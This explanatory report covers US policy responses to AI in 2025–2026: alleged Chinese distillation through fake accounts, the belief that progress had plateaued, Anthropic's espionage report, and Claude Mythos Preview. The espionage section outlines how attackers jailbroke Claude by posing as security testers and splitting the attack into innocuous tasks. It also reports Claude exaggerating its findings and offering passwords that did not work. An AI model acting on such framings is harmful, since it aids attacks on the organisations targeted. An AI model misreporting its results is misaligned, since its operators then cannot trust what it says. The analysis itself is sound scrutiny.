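Suspicion of DeepSeek predates R1. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

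These complaints quickly reached Congress. ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee what they had detected. On 22 April the committee advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

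Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The memo promised to share information with developers and help them coordinate their defences, measures that Lawfare found underwhelming. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings mainly covered the companies' new hacking-capable models but also touched on the memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Seven months later the committee, which had also consulted developers and received other classified briefings, published its finding that much of China's apparent progress came from American models.

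The government's language grew stronger over the year. After Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounted to theft. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory and called distillation "the core" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. They published the advisory shortly before President Xi's visit to the United States, as Daily Maverick (2026) noted, so it may also have had a diplomatic purpose.

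The memo, the advisory and the committees' report probably all rest partly on the same companies' logs, which the public cannot inspect, so an official who reads all three may mistake them for independent confirmations. The intelligence agencies may well have their own evidence, especially about what Beijing knew, but they have not published it. Anthropic's numbers deserve some trust because admitting that 24,000 fake accounts got in is embarrassing, though the admission also helps the case for sanctions on its competitors.

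The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. These papers show that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, but they don't document fake accounts or show how much of a leading model's ability came from distillation.

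The distillation the companies allege would be too small to replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal in post-training. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. In post-training, a few thousand good examples can teach a skill, and that stage took only 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours.

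The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo's charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. After the accusations against Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In private talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, Reuters reports. DeepSeek's researchers denied in 2025 that they had deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained some of them.

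American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. NPR (2026) reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model. Moonshot had published that model for others to use, though, so this is a weak parallel to the use of fake accounts.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, Chinese progress should slow once American companies learn to block distillation, as Kratsios predicted in his memo. CAISI's estimates between April and July show no slowdown, but they cover different models and only a few months, and nobody has shown that the blocking worked.

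Where a model got its abilities matters much less to the people it is used against. According to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind the American frontier.

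## The 2025 belief that AI progress had levelled off

In January 2025 DeepSeek's models made officials in Washington fear that AI was moving faster than they had realised. By the end of that summer, some officials in the same administration thought that progress was slowing and that warnings about very powerful AI had been wrong. In April 2026 Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, said that "a bunch of people" in the administration were realising that AI had not plateaued as some officials had predicted, according to The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026).

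The word "plateaued" is The Hill's paraphrase. In public, officials mostly made narrower claims: that safety rules would cost too much, that no single model was pulling far ahead of the others, and that AI was not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. Someone could believe all three claims and still expect models to improve quickly.

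### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

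Vance expected AI to transform the economy and did not think it was weak or stalling. He compared it to the steam engine and warned that overregulation could prevent a new industrial revolution. He also allowed that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his speech as a case for permissionless innovation, the principle that developers should not need approval before they try something new. Better evidence that models were improving would not have answered his argument, and might even have made him keener to build them.

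### Buchanan's answer to the charge of hype

Three weeks later Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, gave nearly the opposite warning in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview with Klein (2025). He expected "extraordinarily capable" systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that anything would fully meet its definition within four years, but he thought something like it would arrive.

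Buchanan knew that many people dismissed such forecasts as corporate hype. He answered that he had seen very clear trend lines while in the White House, when he was "decidedly not in a corporate position". That is a good answer to the suspicion that he was selling something, but he still depended on companies for information. He said himself that the government had come to understand earlier technologies by funding them, and lacked that understanding of AI. The Biden administration had required the leading developers to share their safety test results, so some of what he saw presumably came from them. But a trend over several years is harder to exaggerate than a single announcement, especially if outsiders can repeat the tests.

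The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought Klein was far too sure that AGI was imminent, but agreed with him in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that it would matter a lot when it came.

Buchanan accepted much of Vance's speech but denied that safety and opportunity were fundamentally opposed. He cited American railways, where air brakes and better signalling reduced accidents and helped the industry grow. Klein replied with the example of nuclear power, which its supporters believe regulation stifled. Both examples are about how much to regulate a technology whose abilities people roughly understand, so they don't help an official judge what next year's AI models will do.

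### Sacks's case against a take-off

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House AI adviser David Sacks began a post by saying that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He meant predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence.

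Sacks said the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and specialising, for example in coding or mathematics. Companies also kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought impossible in a rapid take-off. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five American companies competing hard and none in control. He also said models could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them heavily and check their work. He therefore considered predictions of mass job losses as overhyped as AGI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this view with a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and other technological changes.

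Sacks wrote that he did not mean to "gainsay" AI progress, praised strong improvements across the top companies, and warned that the race "could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) fairly summarised his main point, which was that competition made a single dominant model look far-fetched.

His evidence was good against the claim that one company had already pulled away, but it showed very little about how fast the whole group was moving. Companies can leapfrog each other only if their models are improving, since each new model has to beat the last one. Suppose two companies take turns releasing a model every three and a half months, and the length of task that the best model can handle doubles every seven months. The first company releases a model that can do one-hour tasks, its rival releases one that can do 85-minute tasks, and the first company follows with one that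 can do two-hour tasks. After 14 months the lead has changed hands four times and the best model can do four-hour tasks. An observer would see clustering and leapfrogging throughout, although the models were improving very quickly.

The clustering also did not rule out a later take-off, because companies could stay close together until one found a way to make AI research much faster.

Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, had seen Krishnan give no reason other than GPT-5. One disappointing product could be evidence against AGI arriving in the next few months, but it could hardly rule it out within five years.

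### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI had raised expectations itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). An official who had believed him in January had good reason to feel misled.

GPT-5 then had a bad launch. Users found errors in simple mathematics and counting, and many asked for the old model back, largely because they missed its personality. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Marcus wrote a New York Times essay about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence. He argued that GPT-5 showed making models bigger no longer worked well, and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations.

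GPT-5 was a poor test of that argument. OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently. The company did not publish the model's size, but outsiders had strong grounds to think it was smaller than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. The name also covered several models, including a fast one for everyday questions and slower ones that reasoned for longer, and many people judged GPT-5 by the version that picked a model for them automatically. Someone who asks a chatbot simple questions will notice little difference when it gets more intelligent, because the old model already answered most of them correctly. Officials who tried GPT-5 themselves could easily have ended up less well informed than before.

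OpenAI also had an unreleased model that was more capable at mathematics than the product. In July that model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Officials could read about the result but could not try the model.

Within weeks of GPT-5's launch, Zvi warned in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the botched release was giving officials in Washington the false impression that AI progress had stalled, just as the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 had led them to overestimate Chinese progress. In both cases, officials judged the whole field by one well-publicised product.

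Anthropic had also damaged the credibility of company forecasts. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Zvi estimated the share at about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that went into finished products. Some readers thought Amodei might have meant only code at Anthropic, but officials could hardly plan around a forecast that vague. Officials were right to be sceptical of company forecasts, but some were also wrongly sceptical of what outsiders had already measured.

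### What measurements showed in 2025

Independent evidence from the time did not show a plateau. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, was in line with several years of rapid growth. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a large margin on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The improvement felt smaller because users had already got used to most of it through the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Companies had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

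The Forecasting Research Institute had asked people in 2022 to predict AI results up to the middle of 2025. It compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Zvi quotes the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
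| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four. The first three results could have come early in the period, before a slowdown, so the Olympiad gold, from July 2025, is the best evidence against a plateau that summer. By the end of September the American government also had its own evidence from CAISI's tests, which had found a newer DeepSeek model much better than R1 at software repairs.

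None of this proved that AGI was near. METR and Epoch AI measured tasks with clear answers, and models did much worse at messy work. But even Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, told another forecaster that he could accept an estimate of 8 to 15 years for AGI. His essay left this out, so a reader might have concluded from it that governments had nothing to prepare for.

### Suspicion of regulatory capture

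Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics accuse large AI developers of exaggerating dangers so that governments will pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

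This suspicion had some basis. Following many different state laws is harder for a startup than for a company with a large legal department, and Anthropic benefits when customers think its models are powerful. These are reasons to oppose a particular law or check a particular claim, but they do not show what a model can do.

Buchanan denied that developers had sought the main federal requirement, a duty to share safety tests. He said they did not know it was coming, and not all of them were thrilled about it. It applied only to the top few companies, so it would have been a strange way to keep startups out. Some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work.

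Officials also heard from people with a financial interest in less regulation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, said senior Biden officials had told him in May 2024 that they would let two or three large companies control AI and that there would be no startups. Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once, pointed to the Biden administration's record of promoting competition. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Sacks was also a technology investor. Startup investors have as much reason to understate the case for regulation as large developers have to overstate it, so officials who discounted Anthropic's warnings should have discounted Andreessen's too.

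Suspicion of AI companies' warnings outlasted the belief that progress had levelled off. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) still reported the accusation that the company's warnings were hype to help it corner the market.

### Policies before and after GPT-5

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration also made an AI deal with the United Arab Emirates and began to prioritize selling American chips worldwide months before GPT-5 came out. Zvi argued that GPT-5's release therefore could not have caused these policies.

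The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said the center would be industry's main contact in the government, compare American and foreign models, and guard against "burdensome" regulation abroad. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

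MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. But Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on weapons and hacking, which the old institute had also covered. However, Buchanan had described the institute as also working on AI accidents, which the new statement did not mention.

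The word "demonstrable" also matters, because it means waiting until someone has demonstrated a danger. A government loses little by waiting if models improve slowly, but if they improve quickly, the demonstration may come only when a company already has the dangerous model and rivals are a few months behind.

Some later policies could have rested on the belief that AI progress had levelled off. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would largely have left AI companies alone, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). Officials also pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Within weeks of publishing the framework, the administration was discussing government reviews of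 new models before release.

### Poor information or ideology

Platformer describes the change as a dismissive administration finally learning that the dangers were real. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Krishnan, who left the White House in mid-2026, disputes that the administration changed its approach. He told the lawyer and podcast host John Quinn that Trump's AI team had arrived with "a very strong worldview" that Biden's policies were too focused on existential risk and that America had to beat China by letting its companies build. He said that the Action Plan had recognised the risks and that a government could reject red tape and still step in to protect power plants and banks.

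Krishnan's account and the dates both suggest that ideology and industrial policy came before the belief in a plateau. Officials chose deregulation and chip exports before they could cite GPT-5 as evidence. They then had a reason to welcome news of a plateau, because selling advanced chips abroad looks much less risky if nobody is about to use them to build a decisive new technology.

Poor information explains the government's lack of preparation better than ideology does. Krishnan said the government felt "caught by surprise" in 2026, and Ball said it "was not prepared". Officials who opposed regulation could still have followed the measurements closely, and they would then have been less surprised. Ball's remark implies that only some officials had predicted a plateau, although the administration broadly agreed on policy. If ideology alone had produced the belief, it would probably have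 been more widespread. However, surprise is a convenient explanation, since a former official would rather admit to missing information than to ignoring it.

The warnings had reached senior people. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance had mentioned AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 with disastrous results. When one of the scenario's creators later pushed back the timeline, Krishnan reacted angrily. Officials who read such scenarios but not the plainer measurements could easily have mistaken a delay in AGI's expected arrival for a plateau in AI progress.

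Rivalry with Anthropic explains less, although it was bitter. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House at one point considered an order to remove the company from government systems. But Sacks's argument against a take-off applied to every developer, and agencies began testing Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. To isolate the effect of rivalry, a researcher would need to compare how officials responded to similar warnings from Anthropic and from a company on better terms with the White House.

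A government's willingness to change course doesn't settle whether its earlier position came from information or ideology. Mythos Preview led the government to change policy within weeks, which a purely ideological government would have resisted. But the model could find and exploit flaws in software that people were already using, so officials who had always demanded a demonstrated danger could act without changing their standards. A better test is whether officials had treated welcome and unwelcome forecasts alike. Vance had not done so in Paris, where he accepted the undemonstrated forecast that AI would bring an industrial revolution but dismissed industry leaders' fears about jobs.

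The most useful evidence would be any briefings on AI progress that CAISI and the intelligence agencies gave the White House in the second half of 2025. If the briefings reported steady progress and officials set them aside, ideology or industrial policy would better explain the belief that progress had levelled off. Poor information would be the better explanation if nobody asked for a briefing, or if the briefings repeated the press coverage of GPT-5.

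## Anthropic's November 2025 report of AI-run espionage

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. A month later, the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack in which AI carried out most of the attack itself.

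The main evidence was Anthropic's record of what the group had asked Claude to do, and officials could not inspect it. Nor could anyone rerun the attack, the way officials can have a benchmark test rerun if they doubt the score. AI developers and security firms publish many such threat reports, and most readers have to take the company's word for what happened.

### What the company reported

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. "A handful" of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage* reports that there were four and that, according to Anthropic,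 the US government was not among the victims.

The attackers jailbroke Claude by claiming to work for a security firm testing defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited some of them, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports for the attackers. It relied mostly on standard open-source tools.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

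Claude also made things up. It frequently exaggerated its findings, offered passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. These errors also make it harder to reconstruct the attack from Claude's records, because some of the successes it reported never happened. Anthropic said it had validated the successful break-ins but did not explain how.

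Anthropic's summary first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. LexisNexis (2025) was among those who repeated the wrong figure. Even the corrected speed is poor evidence of how autonomously Claude acted, because although no person can type several requests a second, a simple script can send them.

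### The missing technical indicators

Investigators who publish a report on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, such as web addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these indicators as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. A ministry that finds these traces on its own network learns that it was a target and confirms part of the report. Anthropic published no indicators and did not name the victims or the tools.

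Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but pointed out that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes both. A pseudonymous hacking specialist, djnn, told readers that the report "smells like bullshit", according to The Stack.

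Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. He also said he could not share all the evidence that pointed to China. CyberScoop does not quote him explaining further. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid telling the attackers what had given them away. That concern is sensible, but other companies accept the risk. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators with its report on a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models.

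### Murphy and LeCun

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned about unregulated AI on the day the report came out, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* ties the accusation to his concern that strict rules would shut out Anthropic's open competitors. LeCun also had an interest in how open models were regulated, since Meta had released them for years.

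Anthropic stood to gain from the report. Semafor observed that the company's disclosures about its models' bad behaviour had strengthened its reputation for transparency. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had boasted that a Claude model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. A researcher then pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. These are good reasons to ask Anthropic for evidence, but they don't show that the attack was fictitious.

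Murphy and LeCun reacted to the report as a whole, but an official can believe that the attack happened without accepting that Claude did 90% of the work or that the Chinese state was responsible.

### Whether the attack happened

The report's most credible claim is that the attack happened. Anthropic had warned the affected organisations, the authorities and rival developers, so many people could have exposed an invented story, and none of them seems to have disputed it publicly. Their silence is weaker evidence than confirmation would be, because organisations that lose data to spies seldom want publicity.

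A victim's account would be much better evidence. Anthropic could see the attackers' prompts, but acknowledged that it could see only their use of Claude. Victims and their security firms can see what happened on the network, but not the prompts. Volexity used this kind of evidence when it inferred from the pace and variety of a group's campaigns, and from some nonsensical decisions, that the group was using language models. If a victim's records matched Anthropic's, two parties with different evidence would agree, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

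### How much Claude did by itself

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% covers only "tactical" work, the steps of the attack itself. Before the attack, people had to build the framework, the software that gave Claude its tasks and kept track of the results. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system.

Suppose people spend 100 hours building the framework, and an attack on one target then takes ten hours of work, nine by Claude and one by a person.

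| Number of targets | Claude's hours | People's hours, including the framework | Claude's share of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 103 | 21% |
| 30 | 270 | 130 | 68% |
| 300 | 2,700 | 400 | 87% |

In all three rows, Anthropic could truthfully report that AI did 90% of the tactical work. Sceptics are right that this figure leaves out a lot of human labour, but people build the framework only once, and each further target then takes them an hour instead of ten. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. His estimate is more useful in a threat assessment than the 90% figure because it suggests how many more attacks the same group could attempt, but outsiders can't check it.

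Officials can check whether AI was capable of such work at the time. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At a House Homeland Security Committee hearing in December 2025, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

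By July 2026, the best American models were completing most of a simulated attack on a company network in tests by AISI and CAISI. These results make Anthropic's warning about the future look sound, but they are much weaker evidence about September 2025 because models had improved so much in between.

### Who was behind it

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier state-sponsored hackers, and the targets suited the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the House committee that the network the group used to hide its identity provided technical evidence. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese holidays.

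The operators' working hours are the easiest evidence to understand but the least informative. They suggest that the operators were in China, but a private contractor or a criminal gang might keep the same hours, and an impostor could imitate them. The infrastructure could provide much stronger evidence of a link to the state, but Anthropic has not published that evidence.

Some experts wondered why Chinese spies would use an American product that its maker was monitoring. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. But Graham testified that the group had used many accounts and a private network to conceal itself, which would be odd if it wanted attention. The group may have wanted the best tool, since DeepSeek's models were far worse at hacking than the best American model in CAISI's tests that year.

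MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, attributes this one to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Intelligence agencies may be able to compare the group's infrastructure with evidence that no company has. No American agency seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed Anthropic's attribution, although American agencies sometimes support companies' accusations in public, as the NSA and two other agencies did over distillation in September 2026.

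### From the report to the hearing room

On 26 November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in its letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article published the same day as the report. The committee attributed most of the details to Anthropic and mentioned Claude's fabrications. But it concluded, without attribution, that the incident "demonstrates" what Chinese state-sponsored hackers can do even when companies "maintain strong safeguards". The claim that the safeguards were strong also came from Anthropic, and the attackers had got past them partly by lying about their jobs.

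CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reported that some experts wanted more technical detail and that others questioned how much the attack had depended on people. The committee's letter mentions neither point. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that the CEO's testimony would be the first time anyone from Anthropic's leadership had appeared before Congress about the campaign.

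On 2 December, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They asked about attacks on government agencies and contractors, whether any had succeeded, and whether his office knew of other cases of AI agents being used this way. These were good questions to put to Cairncross, because he could ask agencies for evidence that Anthropic did not control.

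Graham testified in Amodei's place at the hearing on 17 December. The other witnesses came from Google, a quantum security company and Coates's venture capital firm, and none came from a government agency. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, admitted that many members "feel really unqualified to be in these discussions". Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that he hoped to question officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency soon. He said the agency had lost hundreds of employees that year.

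Some members described the attack in stronger terms than Anthropic had. Brecheen said it showed that complex attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction", although Graham stressed in written testimony that people still had to approve key steps. Seth Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack "against our country", and the other subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, described it as an intentional attempt to undermine the United States. Graham had written that the targets belonged to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not named them.

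No member asked Graham how Anthropic knew who the attackers were, or asked to see its records, but Magaziner pressed him on why detection had taken about two weeks. Several Democrats were more interested in President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Magaziner cited the attack as a reason to stop the sales. Graham warned that such chips could help Chinese laboratories train models as good or better at hacking.

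Graham asked for more government testing of models, better ways to share threat intelligence, and more AI tools for defenders. His opening statement did not ask for restrictions on open models, which LeCun had said such reports were meant to bring about. But Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, several of which release open-weight models. LeCun's suspicion therefore had some basis, though Anthropic was also inviting the government to examine Anthropic's own models more closely.

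Dale Strong, a Republican, asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see when attackers misused AI tools. Graham said he was not familiar with that. When Brecheen asked which part of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic, Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. The hearing did not establish whether anyone in the government had examined the evidence.

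Some members of Congress later asked Anthropic for more information. In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released their letter to Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They complained that Anthropic had still not released the relevant logs.

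## Claude Mythos Preview in Washington, London and Brussels, 2026

Officials had a better chance of checking Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview than its account of the espionage campaign, because a government with access could test the model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and the British government published its own test results within a week. Anthropic had told senior officials in Washington about the model before the announcement, and they began acting the day it was made public. The European Commission had met the company four or five times by mid-May but still could not use the model.

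### What Anthropic claimed and why it held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a project to repair important software before attackers could exploit it. It said Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

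Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

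To attack software, someone must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's testers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block this, so it gave the model only to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

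Anthropic explained in a technical post that over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of them it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document that nobody can use to reconstruct the document. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can release its description, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the company had written that description by April. The hashes made it riskier to invent claims, since a hash that Anthropic never explained would eventually look suspicious, but officials could not use them to check the claims until Anthropic released the descriptions.

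### Washington

Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government, including staff at CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on what the model could do in attack and defence. An unnamed company official said this in *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a 17 April Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. At that point, neither Anthropic nor the government would say which agencies, if any, had used the model.

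On 7 April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They urged the bankers to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*.

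Bessent and Powell had no published independent test to rely on, since AISI's came out six days later, but they hardly needed one. Their advice made sense even to an official who thought Anthropic's claims were probably inflated, because it might prevent a serious theft and would only waste some of the bank engineers' time if the claims were exaggerated. Grounding airliners on one company's word in 2003 was far more expensive.

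Vice President JD Vance had also been talking to company heads. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, describes a call a week before the release with the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and two security firms. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes an April call with different participants, including Elon Musk and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, so there may have been two calls.

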